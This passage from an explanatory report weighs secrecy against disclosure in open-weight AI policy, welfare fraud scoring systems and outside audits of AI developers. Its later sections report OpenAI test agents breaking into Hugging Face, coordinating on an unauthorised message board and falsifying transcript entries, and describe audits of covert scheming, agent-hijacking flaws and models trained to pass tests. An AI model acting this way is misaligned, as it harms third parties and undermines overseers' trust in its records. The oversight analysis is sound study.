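The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. If officials find a problem in a closed model after release, its developer can restrict or withdraw it. With open weights, a review before release is the last chance to prevent the harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both kinds of model. But the US government cannot make a Chinese company submit a model to a voluntary programme, and a rule that bound only American developers might just push users towards Chinese models.

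Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, told a conference that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a July *New York Times* report that the White House preferred a narrower measure, banning particular Chinese models. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed an open letter against regulating open weights. Both companies face price competition from those models. Many of the letter's other supporters make money from open models, so commercial interest is no more reason to distrust one side than the other.

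A ban can stop American companies from using a model openly, but it will not stop a criminal who already has a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if they are applied at the right points. One possible point is the sale of the chips needed to train and run the largest models, which a government can restrict more easily than the copying of files. Governments can also test open models as soon as they appear, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3. Testing cannot bring the weights back, but defenders can use the results to decide which attacks to prepare for.

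## Welfare fraud scoring kept secret so that claimants cannot evade it

Unlike a company that hides a model's weights from thieves and competitors, a welfare office that scores claimants for fraud hides its scoring rules from the claimants themselves, because any of them might be cheating. Most are not, and an honest claimant who is investigated has good reason to ask why.

The argument for secrecy is that claimants who know a rule can evade it. Suppose an office checks every claimant whose savings grew by more than €5,000 in a year. If it publishes the rule, someone with hidden income can keep each account just under the limit, and the inspectors will find less fraud. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues gave this problem its standard mathematical form in *Strategic Classification* (2016). In their model, an office publishes a rule, and each person then changes their details if the benefit exceeds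 the cost of the change. An office that can estimate this cost can allow for the changes by making the rule stricter, so publication makes its work harder but not necessarily impossible.

The Dutch government defended the secrecy of SyRI, its welfare fraud scoring system, by arguing that claimants who knew the rules could evade it. A court had to decide the case without seeing those rules.

### SyRI

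SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, linked government files to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The judgment of The Hague District Court (2020) describes how it worked:

1. Several public bodies asked the minister for social affairs to approve a project. Every project up to the hearing had covered what officials regarded as problem districts.
2. The bodies supplied personal data, which could come from 17 broad categories, including debts, housing, education and health insurance. A government data agency replaced names and addresses with codes.
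3. The agency compared the files with a risk model. Each indicator of fraud earned points, with more points for less probable ones, and a total above a fixed cut-off counted as a potential hit.
4. The agency decoded the hits, and government analysts decided which people deserved a "risk report".

A report could stay on a register for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

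The state withheld the risk model, the indicators and the data used in particular projects because it said citizens could adjust their conduct if they knew them. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but gave the judges no way to check this. The government had already given parliament some examples of indicators, including a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year and a person with several lock-up garages who had registered several vehicles in a short time. Anyone planning fraud could have used these examples, but would not have known how many points each indicator carried.

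On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government should use new technology against it, but found the system insufficiently transparent and verifiable. A person could hardly contest a risk report without knowing how the model worked. No one could establish whether SyRI treated poorer people or immigrants unfairly, a risk the court saw because the system used risk profiles and could draw on so much personal data. No independent body reviewed a project before it began. According to Privacy First, one of the plaintiffs, the state did not appeal.

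The court refused to order the state to release the models from two projects, partly because the claimants could seek them through the administrative courts. It also said that other legal safeguards might make up for a lack of insight into the model. A law that kept the indicators secret but provided for strong independent review might therefore have survived.

The case produced little evidence about what secrecy had protected. The claimants argued that the SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court held that the state did not have to prove in advance that the system was effective.

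### Rotterdam's model

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, were able to examine a comparable system from the inside. Rotterdam had used a machine-learning model since 2017 to decide which of its 30,000 or so welfare recipients to investigate. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the model turned 315 facts about each person into a score between 0 and 1. It used 500 decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the ones before. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 each year. Some only had to show documents, but others had investigators in their homes counting toothbrushes.

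The journalists sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first released the source code used to train the model, a list of the inputs and its own evaluations, and later the trained model. No other agency gave them as much. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts summarising it instead. But the file with the charts also contained the real records, without names or postcodes. Rotterdam said that "this should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided to keep it until they had published their analysis.

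Braun and colleagues compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. They also made two copies of the data and changed a single fact, so that everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. Any difference in scores had to come from how the model used that fact. They counted a score as high if it would have been in the top tenth of the training data.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of a high score | Did the test hold other facts constant? |
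|---|---|---|---|
| People with poor Dutch | People with good Dutch | About 2.2 times | Yes |
| Women | Men | 1.25 times | Yes |
| People with money problems | People without them | More than twice | No |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 times | Yes, apart from the facts that define the two profiles |

Age mattered most, and changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The two tests sometimes gave quite different results. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among people with high scores as in the data overall, but changing everyone in the data to a parent of one child raised the number of high scores by only 9 per cent, so most of the difference for parents came from other facts that tend to go with having children.

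These results do not prove that the model was wrong about any group, because the journalists did not have the records of who had actually broken the rules and could not tell whether groups with higher scores also committed more fraud. The makeup of the training data is harder to defend. Age was the model's most important input, but only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative data set of the same size would have included about 880.

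The model was not very accurate either. Rotterdam evaluated it and found it 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. In the city's random checks, about 21 per cent of recipients had broken a rule. If the 50 per cent refers to the share of investigations that find a broken rule, the model would raise that share to about 32 per cent, and roughly two-thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong.

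Rotterdam could have discovered some of this itself. Its code included a script to check whether the model selected certain groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city says it suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal checks found bias that the city could not remove. A report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund instead attributes the suspension to government-backed auditors, who had warned of biased results and found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The internal checks and the auditors' findings may both have contributed.

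Rotterdam had stopped using the model before disclosing it, so the disclosure does not show whether claimants would have evaded a published model. The city had some reason for caution, because 70 per cent of the inputs were the same in 2020 as in 2017 even though it retrained the model every year. Anyone with an old version would have known most of the next one's inputs. The city welcomed the findings but declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

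### The Universal Credit Advances model

In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. A machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk, and an official decides whether to pay the high-risk ones.

The department first refused to publish the results of its trials. In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, it said that they contained information "that fraudulent actors could use". It later reported that an analysis of the model's fairness raised no immediate concerns, but did not publish the analysis. Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained about this in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

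The charity obtained an analysis through a freedom of information request. *Revealed* (Booth, 2024) reports that the department carried it out in February 2024 and found that the model incorrectly selected people from some groups more than others. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* lists statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. A minister or member of the public who had read only "no immediate concerns" would not have guessed that these disparities existed.

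After criticism from parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department agreed to publish its analysis of bias. DWP then published *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group to an official and how often the official then refused to pay. The department counts each refusal as a correct referral.

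| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Not UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

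The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are the most worrying, because the model referred them far more often and was right less often. The assessment gives only ratios, but invented totals make the effect clearer. Suppose the model refers 50 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and officials refuse 20 of those. On the published ratios, it would refer 140 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, and officials would refuse about 32. The number of people referred for nothing would rise from 30 to about 108. (People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.)

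The figures for foreign nationals are harder to interpret. Officials refused about the same share of referred requests from foreign nationals as from UK nationals, so the model may have been responding to a real difference in the requests. But a refusal is an official's decision, not proof of fraud, and officials may judge some groups' documents more harshly. The assessment gives no results for disability or marital status because too few of the people referred had answered the department's equality questions.

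The department concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model, and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities. It pointed out that a person always makes the decision, that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection, and that the median delay for approved requests is one day. These are reasonable points, though a median does not show how long the longest waits were for claimants who needed the money urgently.

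The department still withholds a good deal. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published in December 2025, DWP withholds the model's architecture, its training data and how often the department uses it, citing an exemption for information that would help criminals. It also withholds the model's name and version number, which could hardly help anyone commit fraud. Knowing how representative the training data is might help a criminal slightly, but in Rotterdam that information exposed one of the worst faults. Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department now withholds some information it used to disclose.

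Jake Hurfurt, the group's head of research, asked in April 2022 for the department's assessments of the data protection risks of using AI against fraud. He received heavily redacted copies and appealed. The First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) dismissed the appeal in March 2026, nearly four years after the request. Hurfurt accepted that some details, such as those about cyber security, should stay secret, but disputed how much more the department could redact.

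The department gave the tribunal two examples of large frauds, but neither supported its argument very well. One group had used stolen identities, and the other had claimed £53.9 million with false documents, resubmitting rejected claims until they succeeded. The tribunal noted that nothing suggested either group had used inside knowledge of how the department processed data. The second group did not need such knowledge, because it could learn from each rejection. By Swire's account, hiding a defence helps least when attackers can try repeatedly and see the result each time, as this group could.

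### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system and let outsiders examine it. Its model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications using data such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. The city gave journalists several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applications, MIT Technology Review reports.

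After its tests revealed bias, Amsterdam revised the model and tried it on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). MIT Technology Review adds that the model was also ineffective.

Openness let people see the bias but didn't show the city how to remove it. A model corrected on old data may still treat new applicants unequally. Common definitions of fairness can also conflict. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applications from one group contain errors, but only 100 of 1,000 from another do. If the city investigates 200 from each group, at least 100 of those it investigates in the second group will have made no errors, even with a perfect model. If it investigates only the applications with errors, it will investigate the first group twice as often.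 Publishing the model can help people debate which result is fairer, but it cannot produce a model that satisfies both sides.

Amsterdam still did better than Rotterdam, which used its model for about four years. Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias and stopped after a pilot. It did better mostly because of the testing, which it could have done in private. Giving journalists access allowed the public to learn why the project had failed, and other cities to avoid repeating the failure.

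### What claimants could do with the rules

The pilot had ended before the journalists reported on it, so it cannot show whether applicants would have gamed a published model. That depends on what information the model uses.

| What the model uses | Example | What a claimant who knew could do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the claimant cannot change | Age | Nothing |
| A fact that changes only if the claimant complies | Passing the Dutch language requirement | Pass it, as the law already demands |
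| A fact the claimant can fake | Water use at a registered address, which an earlier Dutch project checked in 65 municipalities | Run the taps in an empty flat |

Law professors Cofone and Strandburg make a broader version of this argument in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019). They argue that people can game a decision in fewer situations than governments and companies claim, even when much about it is public. They ask how closely the facts used match what the office wants to know, how easily people can change those facts, and whether the changes would lead to wrong decisions. If a claimant declares a hidden bank account because a published rule mentions it, the rule has worked. Cofone and Strandburg reject blanket claims about gaming and conclude that an office should decide piece by piece what to disclose.

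A claimant who saw the list of 315 inputs to Rotterdam's model would not have known which to change, since the effect of each depended on many others. But someone with a copy of the trained model could try out false details on it until the score fell.

Some facts also fall into more than one row of the table. The owner of a hidden account could declare it or withdraw the money and keep it at home. A person cannot change their age, but a gang with a thousand stolen identities can choose which ages to use. The evasion argument for secrecy is therefore stronger for organised identity fraud than for ordinary claimants, even when the input is the same.

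### When people guess at a hidden rule

Secrecy can also cause errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models people who cannot see the rule, so they infer it from a sample of earlier decisions and change their details to suit what they think it is. It calls the additional errors that result the "price of opacity", and identifies conditions under which an office would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

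Suppose an office awards points for supporting evidence. Of 100 applicants, 20 start with 3 points, 20 with 4, and so on up to 7. Only those who start with 5 or more are entitled to the benefit. Anyone can add up to two points, perhaps by collecting letters from a landlord, but will do so only if they expect it to make them pass. The office knows this, so it sets the pass mark at 7 rather than 5.

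| Pass mark | What applicants believe | What happens | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, published | It is 7 | All 60 entitled people reach 7 | 0 |
| 7, hidden | It is 6 | People who start with 5 or 6 stop at 6 and fail | 40 |
| 7, hidden | It is 8 | People who start with 5 give up | 20 |
| 5, hidden | They have no idea, so nobody adds evidence | All 60 entitled people pass | 0 |
| 5, hidden | It is 6 | People who start with 4 add two points and pass | 20 |

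With a pass mark of 7, hiding the rule hurts only people who are entitled to the benefit. The office can do as well with a secret mark of 5 as it would by publishing the rule, but only if nobody adapts. Once people begin to guess the rule, the office makes mistakes with either mark.

The example depends on honest people also having to adapt, and on the office knowing how much they can change. It fits an application for a benefit better than a system like SyRI, whose subjects usually did not know that anyone was scoring them. A hidden rule may also confuse honest applicants more than fraudsters if both have to guess it from earlier decisions. A gang that has submitted hundreds of claims has many more decisions to learn from than an honest person applying for the first time.

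### Thresholds and false documents

A government's best reply is to argue for keeping only certain details secret, such as exact thresholds. If an office checks accounts that grew by more than €5,000, a fraudster can use that figure to avoid the check, while an honest claimant gains almost nothing from knowing that it is €5,000 rather than €6,000. The same applies to checks that are easy to get around, such as a comparison with water bills. Publishing such a check could make it useless, and the office may have no better one.

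Small advantages also add up for organised criminals. If a gang submits 10,000 false claims for £500 each, a disclosure that reduces the share the office stops from 30 to 20 per cent would cost it another £500,000. The tribunal in Hurfurt's case accepted that small disclosures, harmless individually, can together reveal a fuller picture, so an agency that has to answer requests one at a time has some reason to worry about later ones.

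This reply supports withholding the cut-offs, the points for each indicator, and the trained model while it is in use, but not the error rates or whether young people are missing from the training data. The Dutch state claimed much broader secrecy, withholding everything that would have let the court check its description of SyRI.

An office can also use checks that nobody can evade by studying the rules. If it examines 2 per cent of claims at random, it has a 98 per cent chance of examining at least one of a gang's 200 claims, even if the gang knows about the checks and has the entire scoring model. Someone making a single false claim faces only a 2 per cent risk of being examined, so random checks cannot replace scoring completely.

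Random checks could also provide evidence about whether disclosure helps claimants evade the model. DWP already sends officials a random sample of requests that the model rates as low risk, to find out how much fraud the model misses. If the department published one more detail about the model and the missed fraud then rose, it would have some support for its argument. Other causes could produce the same rise, so the department would need to repeat the comparison. The result would still be better evidence than two frauds committed without inside knowledge.

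### Confidential review and published results

A court or regulator can examine the rules without publishing them. The judges in the SyRI case received nothing they could check, but the UK tribunal read all five of the department's assessments in full and heard part of the case in private. It found that the assessments described risks poorly and failed to distinguish risks to people's data from risks to the department's systems. Readers of the redacted copies could not have been as sure of this. But Hurfurt had to argue about passages he had never seen, and the tribunal ordered no further disclosure despite its criticism.

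Private review also depends on asking the right question. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens and some other Europeans in the UK, visited the department to ask whether the Advances model discriminated by nationality. In IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it reports that classified information assured it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor". It closed the matter in August 2026. But a model can select foreigners more often without using nationality, as Rotterdam's did through its questions about language. The department's own figures show that non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to face a referral. The authority says it discussed those figures, but the public cannot tell why they did not change its view. (Other bodies give technical testers similar access that the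 public does not have.)

A government can also publish test results while keeping the rules secret, as DWP did in July 2025. Anyone can now see that the model performs badly for older claimants, and can check next year whether retraining has helped. A gang choosing among stolen identities could also learn that the model refers people aged 35 to 44 least often, though an age-group average is a poor guide to how a particular claim will score. The department evidently accepted that risk. With little downside, it could publish how many people in each group it referred unnecessarily, as well as the ratios.

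Neither remedy helps a claimant who wants to contest a particular referral. The Hague court thought being able to do so was important, but DWP's safeguards make it difficult. The department does not tell its officials that a referral came from the model, to avoid influencing them, so they cannot explain the score to the claimant. It could tell claimants that the model referred them after the official has decided. That would not bias the official, and a fraudster would learn little more than the refusal had already revealed.

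## Outside testers who are shown what the public is not

A developer can keep its internals from the public and still show them to a few outsiders it trusts. In Anderson's model, a system is hardest to attack when its testers can read the code and its attackers cannot. Selective access lets outsiders join the testers. AI companies went much further with selective access in 2026 than before. The public has to rely on these few outsiders, so it matters what they may see and what they may say afterwards.

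### What an auditor can learn from outputs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. Black-box testing can prove that a fault exists with a single bad answer, but it cannot prove that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor tests a random sample of 3,000 customer requests and gets no dangerous answers. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than about one such request in 1,000. If customers send ten million requests a day, there could still be about 10,000 dangerous answers a day. The estimate also does not cover attackers, who do not choose their requests at random.

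A black-box auditor can't study the model separately from its filters. If the system refuses a request, the auditor may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter, which matters if someone steals the weights and runs them without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues describe black-box access, white-box access, and partial versions in between. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and uses the system.

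| Access | What the auditor sees | A question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Requests and answers | Does the system give dangerous answers to these requests? |
| White-box | Weights and internal signals, with the ability to train the model further | Could someone bring back an ability that the developer trained the model to hide? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Did the developer already know about this fault, and what did it do? |

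Casper and colleagues illustrate white-box testing with sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. An auditor without internal access can only collect examples of those answers, but one with access can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal signals. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics, which is better evidence than any number of harmless answers. It still isn't proof, because the model may store the information in a form the program misses, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

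Documents and training data can be as useful to an auditor as weights. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has already run can run different ones, and can look for groups missing from the training data if given access to it. The training data for Rotterdam's welfare model had such gaps, which journalists found only because the city sent them the data by mistake.

The paper describes early 2024, when the known outside audits of leading models had used black-box access and a little documentation. Its evidence is older still; for example, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who prepared them on an open-weight model and then sent them to the closed models. These attacks show how much weights help, but also that outsiders could do a good deal without the target's own weights. Three of the co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models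 for AI companies and stands to gain from deeper access.

### How to stop testers leaking

Every additional reader could leak what they see. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to reduce this risk.

A technical way to protect the weights during an audit is to keep them on the developer's servers and let auditors send programs to run on them. In one version, auditors experiment freely on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs their finished tests on the real ones. The interface needs careful design because some measurements reveal the weights indirectly, as Carlini and colleagues showed when they calculated a model's last layer from its output scores. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest having someone settle disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

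Auditors can instead work in a secure room at the developer's offices, which costs more but lets them work more flexibly. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites.

Legal measures include confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, which financial auditors have followed for years. Casper and colleagues argue that with these protections an auditor need not be more likely to leak than an employee, and may be less likely to, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. The comparison is fair for a single visit but weaker for an organisation that works inside several competing companies, as one now does.

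### Government testers in 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI, had tested its safeguards, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

| | CAISI at OpenAI | AISI at OpenAI | Both institutes at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
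| What the testers received | Early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user | Prototype safeguards, models without some guardrails, internal policies, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor for misuse | Prototype filters and their scores, unprotected models, design documents and a list of known flaws |
| Flaws reported | Two | More than a dozen | "A range", with no total |
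| Time to fix | One business day | No figure | No figure |

The two flaws CAISI found could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless. It learned otherwise only after more work, and a tester with a shorter contract might have stopped before then.

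AISI's work at OpenAI ran from May until at least August. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each round so that AISI could test them again. By the end, according to OpenAI, getting past all the safeguards required sophisticated techniques, and developing such an attack set off many alarms. Anthropic reports that one discovery led it to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that one fault.

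Both companies say that deeper access helped the testers, but neither reports a comparison with testers who lacked it. A fair comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same model and the same number of weeks, show only one team the internals, and count the flaws each found. The flaws with a known repair time are a poor test of the claim because CAISI found them in the released version, which any customer could have examined. CAISI's early access had, however, helped it understand the product's design.

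OpenAI says that AISI found some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. This is a reason to value inside access, but a count of the flaws found can overstate its benefit, since attackers might never have discovered some of them. OpenAI was still right to fix them, because a company that leaves a flaw open on the grounds that only an insider could find it is relying on every insider to keep quiet.

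The institutes published very little. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, then refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST (2025), published by CAISI's parent body, does the same. The public therefore learned the results of the government tests from the tested companies.

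### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR had done similar work earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

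METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. METR also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. An outsider with a customer account would not have had access to any of this.

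The investigators had expected to spend two days on site. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out in a draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They estimate that the final set covers slightly more than 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Their right to describe gaps in the evidence may have helped them get the additional transcripts, because OpenAI could expect readers to notice if they reported that most were missing.

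The remaining limits were considerable:

- The investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.
- OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a period ending on 13 July. They left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would help.
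- The investigators could not read everything, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. The analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken a small part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.
- At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small tests.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but they can see where the noted gaps are.

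METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also admits that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Even honest investigators would face this pressure.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and study the training data. In August, METR's staff could not run the main model, and the agreed questions did not cover training.

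### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent assessment.

Apollo Research had been asking for such access. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from being hired to do this testing, but the argument is sound. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and whether anyone notices depends on the company's monitoring as well as the model.

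Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and then, in October, gave six METR researchers much broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see the evidence and share their conclusions. Evaluators who see a withheld document can also judge which of these two reasons for secrecy applies to it.

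According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch, the METR team received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can publish without approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

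OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may see, depending on their task. It includes unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The four assessors have separate jobs:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI would notice.
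- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and is expected to test its monitoring.
- Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, the ones meant to show whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal signals of models, will help to monitor and correct training runs.

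Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. If Apollo's team began when its pilot was announced, it will finish in mid-March 2027, so the public won't learn for some time whether the access was good enough.

The terms differ a good deal between the two companies, and OpenAI's are already better for outsiders than they were in August.

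| | August investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people | Six people | Six people |
| Talking to staff | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI |
| What the company can have removed | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, including customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
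| Can the team explain the effect of removals? | Yes, usually in wording agreed with OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praises the choice of assessors but agrees that they have less access than an employee. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's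 researchers.

### Who chooses and pays

In all these cases the developer chose which testers got access. Anderson's doubts about evaluators paid by a vendor apply here too, and a developer can decline to invite a critical tester back. METR's admission shows that this risk can influence even a tester that takes no fee.

Financial ties between testers and AI companies make the problem worse. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also says that evaluators should be independent and should not hold shares in it. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but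 its joint business with Anthropic would not meet the open letter's standard. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar concern about independence, because OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts somewhat in favour of its independence.

Non-profit evaluators that raise their own funds avoid the direct conflict of interest, and some of Anthropic's planned pilots would work this way. But these evaluators are small, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay for the work in the long run. A levy on developers, paid into a common fund, would separate the funding from the choice of tester. Both the levy and any audit that a developer could not refuse would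 require a law.

Because AI companies use the same few outside testers, METR can compare Anthropic's practices with OpenAI's, which nobody inside either company can do. But it also holds both companies' secrets. The headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* mention conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, the usual protections against staff carrying one client's secrets to another.

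### What testers may publish

A confidentiality agreement can hide faults as well as trade secrets. The best remedy so far is to give testers the right to describe the limits of their own work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights. If OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can still publish the conclusion and explain how the removal affects a reader's ability to judge it. By contrast, the UK authority that looked into the Universal Credit Advances model gave the public little more than its conclusion.

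OpenAI accepts part of this principle in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, which says that outside evaluations increasingly need to disclose the system tested, the methods and resources used, and the checks on the results. Casper and colleagues had already reached much the same conclusion, because finding no problems means little unless readers know how thoroughly the auditor could look for them.

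Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says that a monitoring program was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the logs, it can report the gap. If it does not, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing the claims of an employee who may be mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI block testimony when Apollo has no documents to check it against.

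Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the three shared. A company needs some control over what its staff disclose, but a written rule on what they may tell an evaluator without asking first could prevent much of the fear.

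### Six people in a large company

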